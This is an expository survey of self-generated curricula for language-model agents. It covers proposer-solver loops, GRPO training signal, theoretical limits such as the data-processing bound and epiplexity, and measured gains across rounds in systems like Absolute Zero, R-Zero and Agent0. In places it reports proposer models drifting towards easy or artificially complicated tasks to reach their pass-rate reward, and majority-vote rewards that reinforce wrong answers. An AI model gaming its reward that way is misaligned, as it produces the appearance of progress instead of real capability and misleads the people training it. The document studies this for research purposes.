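# Self-generated curricula for language-model agents: whether repeated rounds keep paying off and whether they create new capabilities

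## What a self-generated curriculum is and how its gains are measured

In machine learning, a curriculum orders a model's training examples from easier to harder. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the dataset stays fixed, one component scores the difficulty of each example, and a scheduler decides what comes next. A self-generated curriculum replaces the fixed dataset with practice tasks written by a language model. The same model or a partner attempts them, and the results shape the next batch. This is attractive largely because it saves human effort. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for training and testing AI agents, whose creators spent five months of human effort on generating its data.

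It is unclear whether a model that repeats the process many times would keep improving or would get most of the gain in the first few rounds. It is also unclear whether the model would become able to do things it could not do before, or only more reliable at things it already managed now and then.

### The loop

Most of the models in question are agents. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read the state of an environment, choose an action, read the result, and continue until a stopping condition is met. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is called only once. A terminal agent, for instance, works at a computer's command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple agent program in which the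 model receives the current terminal output at each step and replies with the keystrokes to send.

In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training updates the model's weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. When a computer can check the result, for example by running tests or a proof checker, researchers call the reward verifiable. It is usually 1 or 0.

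Adding a task writer, or proposer, turns the procedure into a loop. The proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it, a verifier decides whether each attempt succeeded, and an update changes the solver's weights (in many systems the proposer's too). One pass through these steps is a round. In the literature that Chen and colleagues survey, the proposer is also called the Challenger, conjecturer or curriculum agent, and the solver is also called the prover or executor.

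*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that each have an instruction, a container (a sealed-off miniature computer with the necessary files), a reference solution and private tests. In a made-up task of this kind, the instruction is to write a file listing how many error messages each of five logs contains. The solver sees the instruction and the container, but not the reference solution or the tests. It makes eight attempts, each from the same starting state. Three produce the right file, and the other five miss every message that spells "ERROR" in capitals. The verifier checks only the final state of the container, so an attempt can pass with either a one-line search command or a long script. The update favours the three successful attempts, and by the end of the round the solver passes nearly every time.

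In round two, the old task becomes a seed task, the starting point for a new one. The proposer first lengthens the reference solution so that it unpacks compressed logs, removes duplicate entries and counts errors by the hour, then rewrites the tests and the instruction to match. Before the task enters training, Li and colleagues require that the reference solution pass the tests in a fresh container, and that the instruction or the files reveal everything the tests check. The solver now succeeds in two of eight attempts, so it has something to learn again.

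In Liu and colleagues' system, the proposer first acts in the environment, then describes what it did as a task and saves the end state as the target, so it has already reached every target it sets. Training alternates between the two roles, with one frozen while the other learns.

### Why the tasks have to move

The solver's eight attempts matter because of how the update works. Many loops use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how well an attempt will go, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO dispenses with that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each with the group:

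advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

With two successes in eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the update makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failures less probable. If all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every difference from the mean is zero. The differences are also zero if all eight fail. In either case, the model has made eight full attempts at the task, but they produce no gradient, meaning no direction in which to change the weights.

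How often this happens depends on the solver's pass rate on the task, the share p of its attempts that succeed. If the attempts are independent, all eight succeed with probability p^8 and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)^8, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

At p = 0.5 this comes to 99%, but it falls to 34% at p = 0.95 and 15% at p = 0.02. The learnable band includes all pass rates strictly between zero and one, though these numbers show that tasks near its edges are less useful for training. The band applies to the pass rate on each task, not the average across a batch. If the solver always passes half the tasks in a batch and always fails the other half, its average pass rate is 50% but it learns nothing.

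One solution is to make more attempts, but the number needed rises quickly as tasks get harder. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of attempts before a group contains both a success and a failure is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, where p is the pass rate. That is three attempts at a pass rate of 50% and about 100 at 1%. Another solution is to give partial credit. In *Explorer-Zero*, an attempt that fails the whole task still earns reward for the subtasks it completes, so a group of eight failures can carry a signal if some attempts completed more subtasks than others.

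With plain 1-or-0 rewards, a fixed set of tasks eventually provides less training signal as the solver improves. *Knapsack RL* shows this in a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on about 17,000 fixed problems, with eight attempts at each. At the start, all eight attempts failed on nearly every problem. In the middle of the run, the share of attempts that contributed a gradient stayed above 40% but never reached 60%. By the thousandth step it had dropped to about 20%, mainly because so many problems had become easy. *DAPO* (2025) reports the same drift and addresses it by sampling problems and discarding those with a pass rate of 0 or 1 until the batch is full. When this was added as the last of several changes, the model's score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 42 to 50.

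Many loops have a gate of this kind. For example, in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the solver tries each proposed problem eight times, and the filter removes any that it solves zero or eight times. A filter can only discard tasks, so the proposer has to supply new ones at the solver's new level. Liu and colleagues reward their proposer with 1 − |2p − 1| for each valid task, where p is the solver's pass rate, plus small bonuses for subtasks and variety. The main reward is highest at a pass rate of one half and zero at either extreme. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, write progressively harder versions of each task ahead of time and move the solver on once more than six of its eight attempts succeed. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, leave the tasks unchanged and vary the help instead, adding written hints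 while the agent mostly fails and trimming them as it improves.

A pass rate of one half maximises the chance that a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, but it probably isn't the single best target. *Knapsack RL* also estimates how much an update raises the pass rate p, and that estimate, p(1 − p)^2, peaks at one third.

*Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) includes a test in which the proposer is frozen, so it does not change as the solver trains. The solver improved on general questions, but on questions that take several linked searches, the gains were limited and some scores fell. Bad tasks, rather than tasks at the wrong level, may partly explain this, since the weaker of the two frozen proposers also wrote poorer questions and the light filtering could let them accumulate.

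### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language models. Programs that learn by playing against themselves go back at least to Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959, and later successes include TD-Gammon in backgammon and AlphaGo in Go. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this kind of training "a perfect curriculum" because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. Ignoring draws, a player who meets an equal wins about half the time, which is the middle of the learnable band, and the win rate stays there without anyone adjusting the difficulty. The rules of the game also determine who won, and no player can set the other a malformed problem.

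Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, extended this from contests to tasks. They split one agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice does something, such as walking to a door and opening it, and Bob must then repeat it or undo it. Bob loses reward for every step he takes. Alice's reward is proportional to max(0, Bob's time − her own time), so she gains when Bob is slow but loses when she takes longer herself. Her best policy is therefore to find the simplest thing that Bob cannot yet do. In a toy corridor of 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because she never set him a long trip. The trained Alice began with short trips and lengthened them.

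This required an environment that the agent could reverse or reset, which guaranteed that Bob's task was possible (or nearly so) and made success easy to check. But a language model that writes tasks in English can ask for something impossible or write a test that accepts a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from proof checkers, which are sound by construction, through test suites and learned judges down to a model's own confidence. Across 1,250 papers, they find that demonstrated improvement tends to follow this ranking, though they call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. Games are at the top of the ranking and automatically provide an opponent, so success in games is weak evidence about how a task-writing loop will behave.

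### Three curves, and one that counts

Papers on these loops plot three different things against the number of rounds, and it is easy to take one for another.

Researchers usually measure task difficulty by how often some model passes the tasks or how many steps a solution needs. Fan and colleagues had a set of terminal tasks rewritten over fifteen generations and tested the results on three strong models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At the two more aggressive settings, pass rates fell steadily to zero. None of the three models was being trained at the time, so the decline reflects changes in the tasks. Measured difficulty can therefore rise without any agent improving. It can also rise because a task is flawed, such as when its tests require something the instruction never mentions.

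The reward the solver earns in training is nearly useless by itself as a measure of gains, because it depends on both the solver and the tasks. If the solver improves every round but the proposer keeps the solver's pass rate at one half, the reward curve stays flat. The curve can also rise without the solver learning anything, because the proposer has drifted towards easy tasks.

Only the score on an outside benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that neither role wrote, shows that the agent has improved. Terminal agents are usually tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Pi and colleagues describe as 89 tasks that people wrote and verified by hand. *SETA* (2026), which adapts terminal tasks to the current level of the model in training, reports such a result for a model with eight billion parameters, which scored 12%, or 3.3 times the score of the base model (the model before the loop began). One task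 out of 89 is about 1.1 percentage points, so a small change between two rounds may be noise. Fan and colleagues average five runs for each score on a later version of the benchmark.

A before-and-after comparison also cannot show whether the later rounds did anything. For that, someone has to run the outside benchmark after every round. If each round adds less than the one before, the loop has diminishing returns, which does not by itself imply a ceiling. Saturation means that further rounds add little or nothing, and published loops often get there early. Collapse is worse: further rounds lower the solver's score, or the tasks degenerate. (Liu and colleagues use "reward collapse" for something much more local, a single group whose attempts all earn the same reward.)

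Whether the abilities are new is a separate matter, and an ordinary benchmark score cannot settle it. Such a score is normally the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The more useful measure here is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which for a task with pass rate p equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Simply making k attempts and seeing whether one works gives a noisy estimate, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) generates a larger number n, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

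pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The measure is a close relative of the mixed-group calculation. As *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out, the chance that a group of eight gives a signal is pass@8 minus the chance that all eight succeed.

If a base model solves a task on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2% but its pass@100 is 87%. A loop that lifts the pass rate to 90% greatly improves the benchmark score and makes the agent far more useful, but the base model could already usually solve the task within 100 attempts. A new ability would be a task outside the base model's capability boundary, the set of tasks it solves at least once in a stated number of attempts. The number has to be stated because a model with a true pass rate of 1% will still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

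Researchers disagree about whether trained agents cross that boundary, and GRPO gives some reason to doubt that they do. With 1-or-0 rewards, a task that the solver never completes contributes no gradient, so the update can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred by chance at least once. Repeated rounds weaken this argument, because a solver that has become reliable at one task may then find by chance the solution to a harder one that was previously out of reach. A loop that writes its own tasks is meant to make this happen repeatedly.

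## What theory says about the limits of a closed loop

A model that learns from tasks and answers it wrote itself seems to gain information without a new source. The standard objection rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another. Under this theorem, processing data cannot increase the mutual information between the data and what it describes. A program can blur, crop or sharpen a photograph, but without other access to the scene, its output holds no more information about the scene than the photograph did.

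Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to self-training. Let X stand for the capability the model is trying to acquire and P_t for its weights at round t. The model generates data from its weights, and training turns the old weights and the data into new weights P_(t+1). If neither step uses any outside signal about X, then

I(P_(t+1); X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

where I is mutual information. However many rounds it runs, such a loop ends with no more information about its target than the base model had, and it may lose some.

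Many loops do not meet the condition. Wang and colleagues note that external data or ground-truth verification can bring in new information. When a container runs a task's tests, for example, the result depends on how a real computer behaves as well as on the model. The bound applies most directly to loops in which a majority vote or the model itself is the judge. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make a similar distinction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A model that learns only to reproduce its own outputs will not change if the training works perfectly. If it also judges those outputs, a rising score may just mean that it agrees with itself more often. They count proof checkers, experiments and executable specifications as sources of outside correction.

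Even in a fully closed loop, the bound leaves room for a model to improve at answering in a single attempt, because it limits only what the weights determine. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 60% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered. The most common answer among a hundred attempts is then almost certainly right, so the weights already determine the solution. Training the model to give that answer in a single attempt could raise its pass rate from 60% to nearly 100% without any outside information.

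Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe a case that is harder to reconcile with the objection. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the training algorithm both have short descriptions, so by the classical measures the finished network contains almost no information, which is plainly wrong. Those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules and would learn nothing from watching it, but real learners have limited computing power.

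### Information that a limited learner can use

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, build their reply on this point. They concede that a model generating tasks, solutions and feedback from its own weights creates no new information in the classical sense, but argue that what matters for training is how much structure a learner of limited capacity can extract from the data. They measure this with epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), which Finzi and colleagues defined.

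The definition starts from the cheapest way to describe some data X. One can send a program P that predicts the data, followed by corrections wherever its predictions fall short. The total length is

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E is an average over the data. With logarithms to base 2, something the program considered a one-in-eight chance costs three bits to correct. The learner has a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computation, and only programs within those budgets count. Call the one with the lowest total P\*. Its length |P\*| is the epiplexity. The other term, E[log 1/P\*(X)], is the bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to this learner.

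Suppose there are three streams of a million bits each (the numbers are made up). The first repeats "01", so a program of perhaps 50 bits predicts it perfectly and there is almost nothing to learn. The second is encrypted. No program within the budget can beat guessing, so the best program is again about 50 bits long, and the corrections take the full million bits. For the third, a program of 200,000 bits reduces the corrections to 300,000 bits. The total of 500,000 bits is half what guessing requires, so the long program is worth having, and the epiplexity is 200,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues give colour gradients, shuffled pixels and photographs of animals as real examples of the three cases. Liu, Qi and colleagues call the middle ground between predictable and random-looking data a "Goldilocks Zone".

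This requirement is related to the learnable band but stricter, because a pass rate doesn't show whether practice would help. If a proposer asks the solver to guess the result of a coin toss, the pass rate is one half, in the middle of the band, but there is no structure to learn.

Epiplexity also depends on the learner. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator looks like noise to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can predict it exactly. Likewise, tasks that look like noise to a small solver may have plenty of structure that a larger one can learn.

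A model can make such data from its own weights because some tasks are much easier to set than to solve. A proposer can write a short program, choose an input and run the program to get the output. The solver then gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output, which may take reasoning. One-way functions from cryptography are the extreme case, because they are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Liu, Qi and colleagues cite a result that for such functions the backward direction is harder to predict than the forward one, by an amount that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the input's length. But a solver could never learn to reverse a true one-way function, so its outputs would be useless as training tasks. The gap in difficulty between setting and solving a task has to be small enough for the current solver to close, and it has to grow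 as the solver improves.

### What the measurements found

Liu, Qi and colleagues tested these ideas on three kinds of Python task from Absolute Zero, a system in which a model writes coding tasks for itself and a Python interpreter checks the answers. In deduction tasks, the solver predicts a program's output. In abduction tasks, it finds an input that gives a stated output. In induction tasks, it writes a program that matches a set of inputs and outputs. Nobody can search through every possible program for P\*, so the researchers trained a model on the data and added up how much worse it predicted each token when it first saw it than after training. A large total means the model learned a lot from the data.

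One experiment varied both the model that proposes tasks (the proposer) and the model that learns from them. The learners were Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger proposers wrote data with more learnable information. Qwen3 4B's data had the most, although it is smaller than the other two proposers, but it belongs to a newer generation. Induction tasks contained far more learnable information than the other kinds of task.

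As the learner got larger, the learnable information rose and then fell. Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute the fall to memorisation, since a large enough model can store the examples without learning the pattern behind them. The fall may also have occurred because larger models started with less left to learn about short Python programs.

The other experiment trained a three-billion-parameter model by self-play for nine rounds and measured the epiplexity of each round's tasks. The solver's reward rose on all three kinds of task, but epiplexity did not grow steadily. For induction, it was about 76,000 bits in five rounds and between 459,000 and 474,000 in the other four. For abduction, it started at 49,000, peaked at 183,000 and ended at 49,000. Meanwhile, the solver's ability declined and the proposer's tasks collapsed into a few patterns.

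The tasks themselves are unlikely to have become six times richer and then poorer again from one round to the next, and the method may explain part of the swing. It measures epiplexity at the pass through the training data that gives the shortest total description. Because the measured value rises with every pass, choosing a slightly earlier or later pass can change the result substantially. The experiment is good evidence that reward can rise while the loop is stalled, but weaker evidence about how much the tasks changed.

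Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure. They train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then check how much harder the next round's are for it to predict. They ran a four-billion-parameter mathematics model for fifteen rounds. The measure reached zero at round 3, while accuracy peaked at 43% in round 4 and fell to 29% by round 15. The measure is useful for detecting repetition, but it would also count random text as new, a mistake that epiplexity is designed to avoid. They say this loop checked answers against the correct ones, so it was not closed in the sense of their bound. The model still got worse, so a lack of outside information cannot fully explain such declines.

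Liu, Qi and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Update the proposer and verifier along with the solver.** This keeps the tasks from becoming too easy. One way to do it is to work backwards from the stronger solver's output, for instance by writing new instructions to match code it has produced.
- **Let the model's capacity grow.** A fixed model can absorb only so much structure, so later rounds should add parameters or allow longer reasoning.
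- **Bring in outside material chosen for the current solver.** The proposer would look for documents or environments related to the solver's recent failures and write tasks around them. A fixed collection of documents would eventually run out of new things to teach.

Neither experiment tests whether these remedies keep a loop going, and learnable information fell for larger learners, which complicates the case for simply adding parameters. Liu, Qi and colleagues say that epiplexity is recent and not yet widely validated, that it cannot replace accuracy, and that some of the structure it counts may be useless for a given task. Finzi and colleagues also warn that it does not guarantee transfer to any particular task. They show that a closed loop can in principle teach a model something, but they do not estimate how much or for how long.

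### Learning from filtered answers

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does offer an estimate for a simpler kind of loop, in which the questions come from outside and the model generates only the answers. In each round, the model answers n questions, a verifier discards the wrong answers, and the model trains to imitate the rest. Unlike GRPO, this method does not use the wrong answers for training.

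With unlimited data, a single round would be enough. Every answer that survives the filter is correct, so a model that imitated them perfectly would always be right. In practice the data are limited, and the amount depends on the model's own ability. A model with pass rate x gets about nx correct answers to learn from. If it improves, it collects more of them in the next round, which helps it improve again. Leaving out a small correction, the theory guarantees with high probability that

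next pass rate ≥ 1 − γ − A/√(nx)

Here γ is the share of questions on which the model may do far worse than its average, and A combines several constants.

Suppose γ is 0.05 and A/√n is 0.2. A model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed pass rate of 58% after one round, 69% after two and about 71% from the third round on. The feedback weakens because the model can never collect more than n correct answers per round. Raising the pass rate from 30% to 60% doubles the training data, but raising it from 70% to 75% adds little. With four times as many questions per round, the guarantee levels off at about 84%. If the model starts below about 5%, the guarantee gets worse each round because there are too few correct answers to learn from.

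The formula gives a minimum, so it shows that guaranteed performance levels off but not that actual performance must. Liu, Dong and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and the results mostly follow the same pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen3-32B rose from 38.6% to 41.5%, 43.1% and then 43.8% over three rounds. The smallest model they tried started at 3% and finished slightly lower. On a set of simpler mathematics problems, which were too easy for it, Qwen3-32B slipped from 97.9% to 96.7%. The number of questions also mattered a great deal. Qwen3-8B, which started at 27.5% on GSM8K, fell to 23.5% with 600 questions per round but rose to 30.7% with 2,400. Three rounds is a short test of whether performance levels off, though the curves also flattened well below 100% in a separate experiment on finding shortest paths through a network.

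The same theory covers easy-to-hard ordering. Liu, Dong and colleagues compare a model that trains on one difficulty level per round, from easiest to hardest, with a model that sees an even mixture of all levels every round. Both get the same number of questions. They prove that the staged order has the better guarantee under certain conditions:

- The steps in difficulty are moderate. If they are tiny, staging hardly differs from mixing, and if they are large, success at one level produces too few correct answers at the next.
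- The size of the steps is fairly predictable.
- The model starts with a high enough pass rate.
- Each round has enough questions. The advantage disappears abruptly below a critical number, which in the shortest-path experiment was mostly between 2,000 and 3,000.

In practice, partial staging, somewhere between an even mixture of levels and strictly separate ones, worked best on nine of the ten kinds of mathematics problem tested. On one kind of arithmetic problem, partial staging beat the mixture by 17 percentage points and full staging beat the mixture by 11. Full staging did worse than the mixture on four of the ten, though some of those differences were within the noise.

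### A walk through a graph of theorems

In that theory, the supply of questions is fixed. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study a loop that keeps producing new questions, and reach a much more optimistic result. They treat all theorems as points in an infinite graph. Two theorems are neighbours if, for every solver of the kind under study, the success rates on the two differ by at most p/2, where p is the success rate that counts as having learned a theorem.

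The loop starts by training the solver on theorems with known proofs until the solver has learned all but a small fraction ε of them. The proposer then replaces each theorem with a random neighbour. Since the solver proves the old theorem at a rate of at least p, it proves the neighbour at a rate of at least p/2. If p is 0.8, that is at least 40% of attempts, so eight attempts have at least a 98% chance of producing a proof. A proof checker confirms the proof, the solver trains on the new theorems until its success rate is back above p, and the next round begins. Without that retraining, the guarantee would no longer hold after two steps.

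Whether this leads anywhere depends on the shape of the graph. Chen and Li require that for every finite set of theorems A,

κ × (number of edges leaving A) ≥ total number of edge ends at theorems in A

for some constant κ. However many theorems the solver has learned, a fixed share of their connections must lead to theorems outside the set.

A branching tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets this condition with κ = 3, but a ring does not. One of Chen and Li's examples is a ring of problems that each ask for the exponent z in an equation g^z = h, where neighbouring problems have exponents that differ by one. After a solver has learned a thousand consecutive problems on this ring, only two new problems are next to them, so it can learn at most two more per round.

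When the condition holds and ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the solver has learned by round t grows at least in proportion to

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

which is exponential growth. The limit on ε is there because each round loses some theorems to imperfect training, and the spread through the graph has to outpace the loss. For the three-neighbour tree, ε must be below about 5.6%. At an error of 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% a round and doubles roughly every seven rounds.

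Chen and Li acknowledge that a solver could learn a large number of uninteresting theorems, such as endless variations on arithmetic. They are particularly concerned about graphs in which theorems form dense clusters with few links between them, because a random walk can spend a long time in one cluster. They suggest a proposer that favours neighbours leading to different parts of the graph. They prove that, for one special family of clustered graphs, this proposer spreads between clusters faster by a factor on the order of M/r², where M is the number of theorems in each cluster and r is the number of clusters that each one touches.

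### Why one levels off and the other grows

The two theories do not contradict each other. They make different assumptions and measure different things.

| | Filtered answers | Theorem graph |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | A fixed set of questions or difficulty levels | An infinite graph, where new neighbours are always available |
| Training in each round | A fixed number of questions, with only the correct answers kept | Enough data to reach the same low error every time |
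| Measure of progress | Share of questions solved, at most 100% | Number of theorems learned, with no maximum |
| Result | The guarantee levels off | The number grows exponentially |

The share of a fixed set of tasks that a solver can complete must eventually level off, whatever the training method. Similarly, if the graph had only a million theorems, growth would stop at a million. The exponential result therefore assumes that new tasks never run out and that the solver can always learn them.

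Chen and Li's assumption about learning is a strong one. It lets the same class of solver reach the same low error on any collection of theorems with known proofs, using the same number of examples, however advanced the theorems are. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, which is why Liu, Qi and colleagues want its capacity to increase. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools by self-play, provides some evidence that size matters. Its smaller models typically peaked around the third round, while larger ones improved more slowly but for longer.

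The assumption about new tasks is probably the first to fail. In the theory, a perfect source supplies the neighbours of any theorem, and the proposer picks among them at random. The proposer earns no reward, so it can't learn to exploit one. Most real proposers are language models trained with a reward for producing tasks at a certain pass rate, and they can find easy ways to reach that rate. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which reports a run of 200 rounds in the proof language Lean, attributes the plateaus of earlier systems to proposers that drift towards artificially complicated problems of no use to the solver. In the graph, such problems form a large cluster with few edges leading out. The solver could keep proving new theorems inside it without getting any better at the ones people care about.

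## Round-by-round results of loops that start without data

The most ambitious loops run so far give the proposer no human-written tasks to start from. Researchers call these loops "zero-data", but the term refers only to the practice tasks. The models were still pretrained on a great deal of human mathematics and code.

### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system whose deduction, abduction and induction tasks Liu, Qi and colleagues later measured. One model acts as both proposer and solver, starting from a single example program that returns its input. For deduction and abduction, the model writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs them to get the output. The interpreter supplies the correct answer, so the proposer does not need to know it. The system discards a program if it crashes, uses packages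 that could harm the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs.

Suppose a program sorts a list and drops the first element, and the output is [4, 7]. In abduction, the solver must find an input that produces this output. The interpreter would accept either [7, 2, 4] or [4, 1, 7]. In induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes several inputs and a short description. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also works on the hidden half, so it can't pass by listing the answers it has seen.

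If the solver's pass rate on a task is p, the proposer's reward is

1 − p if p is above 0 and below 1, and otherwise 0

The proposer receives a reward of 0.9 for a task that the solver passes 10% of the time and 0.5 for one that it passes half the time, so its reward is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can still learn from.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written coding and mathematics benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, rose from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems, though that model started from a different Qwen variant. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, even though every practice task was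 about Python code. The seven-billion-parameter coder gained 15.2 points in mathematics and 5.0 in coding.

In Absolute Zero, the model proposes tasks, solves them and updates at every training step, instead of training the two roles in long separate phases. On tests that resemble the practice tasks, the two larger coder models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off.

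### R-Zero and the majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the interpreter. Their proposer writes mathematics questions in ordinary language, and nothing outside the loop supplies the answers. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same base model, and each round has these steps:

1. The proposer trains while the solver stays frozen. The solver answers each proposed question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. As in *Explorer-Zero*, the proposer earns most at one half, here when half the answers match the label. It loses some reward for questions that resemble others in the batch.
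2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree with the label.
3. The solver trains on the remaining questions and earns a reward of 1 whenever it gives the label.

This reward depends on whether the solver's answers agree, not on whether they are correct. Suppose the solver answers "12" five times, "15" three times and "9" twice. The proposer gets the highest possible reward and the question passes the filter. If the right answer is 15, training on this question makes the solver more likely to be wrong. The filter does remove some bad questions, because widely scattered answers often mean a question is unclear. In a one-round test, removing the filter lowered scores by only 0.7 points in mathematics but by about 6 points on tests of general reasoning.

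Huang and colleagues ran three rounds on each of four models and averaged the scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-4B went from 42.6 to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after successive rounds, and Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7. The other two were OctoThinker models, which are Llama models with further training. The three-billion-parameter model went from 26.6 to 27.8, 28.2 and 29.3, and the eight-billion-parameter model from 36.4 to 37.8, 38.2 and 38.5.

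The Qwen models made about four-fifths of their total gain in the first round. Some of that gain did not require a trained proposer. Qwen3-8B reached 51.9 after practising on questions from an untrained proposer, a gain of 2.7 points, compared with 4.2 in round one of the full loop.

The later gains are small enough to depend on which benchmarks are averaged. In the last round, Qwen3-4B's average score rose by 0.6 points, entirely because of a 4.8-point rise on the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Its combined score on the other six benchmarks fell slightly. A wider average that adds three general reasoning tests peaked at 34.9 in round two and fell to 34.6 in round three.

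Huang and colleagues also checked the majority-vote labels used to reward the solver. They took 200 questions from each round and treated answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as correct. The labels were right 79% of the time in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three, so by round three they rewarded a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions.

The same samples can be used to separate question difficulty from solver ability. The round-one solver scored 59% on the round-one questions, 53% on the round-two questions and 47% on the round-three questions, so the questions had become harder. On the round-one questions, the base model scored 48%, the round-one solver 59% and the round-three solver 61%. Two more rounds of harder questions therefore added only two points, or four questions out of 200.

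In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero as a comparison for their own system and found that R-Zero peaked at round two and then declined. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report a similar rise and fall in every method they studied that rewards a model for its confidence or the agreement among its answers. They argue that the early gains occur because a model's confident answers tend to be right, and that training collapses when this stops being true. R-Zero's falling label accuracy fits this explanation but doesn't establish the cause on its own, because the questions were also changing.

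### Adding tools and search

*Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept R-Zero's majority vote and gave the solver a code interpreter, so it can run Python in the middle of its reasoning and continue from the result. The proposer earns extra reward for questions on which the solver uses the tool, up to four calls, to move the curriculum towards problems that need computation. Agent0 makes smaller updates on questions where the solver's answers disagree, to limit the damage from wrong labels.

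With Agent0, the mathematics average rose from 42.6 to 52.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 49.2 to 58.2 for Qwen3-8B. The larger model's gain of 9.0 points is the "18%" improvement in the paper's abstract, which is a relative figure. R-Zero reached only 49.1 and 54.7 from the same two models, but its solver did not have the interpreter that Agent0's had. When Xia and colleagues gave the untrained models the interpreter, they scored 44.2 and 53.2. Access to the tool thus accounts for 4.0 of the larger model's 9.0 points, and training for the other 5.0.

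*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to agents that answer questions by searching. Feedback from the solver guides the proposer towards harder questions, which have short answers that a program can check. The resulting agents match or beat strong ones trained on human-curated questions and answers. Because this comparison uses finished agents, it gives little evidence of what a further round would add. *Tool-R0* provides some evidence on that, since its smaller models peaked early, much as the smallest Absolute Zero model levelled off before the others.

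### When no program can check the answer

Chen and colleagues found that self-training tends to degrade where answers cannot be checked, but two loops from 2026 are partial exceptions. Both train models on open-ended tasks such as writing, planning and giving advice, and both use a model as the judge.

In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The judge reads the same article, writes yes-or-no criteria for a good response, and later grades the solver's response against them. The solver is given only the task and must search for the information it needs. Because the judge has the article, it can catch omissions that the solver misses, even though both started as the same model. The articles also bring in information from outside the loop.

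Kwan and colleagues ran three rounds on three models and measured each model's average score on eight open-ended benchmarks, graded by GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 24.4 to 30.9, 33.0 and 34.8 after successive rounds, and Qwen3-8B from 37.7 to 39.7, 41.9 and 43.1. OLMo-3-7B, from a different model family, rose from 30.7 to 35.8, 37.9 and 38.5. Training the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts gave scores close to these final ones, at 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0 respectively.

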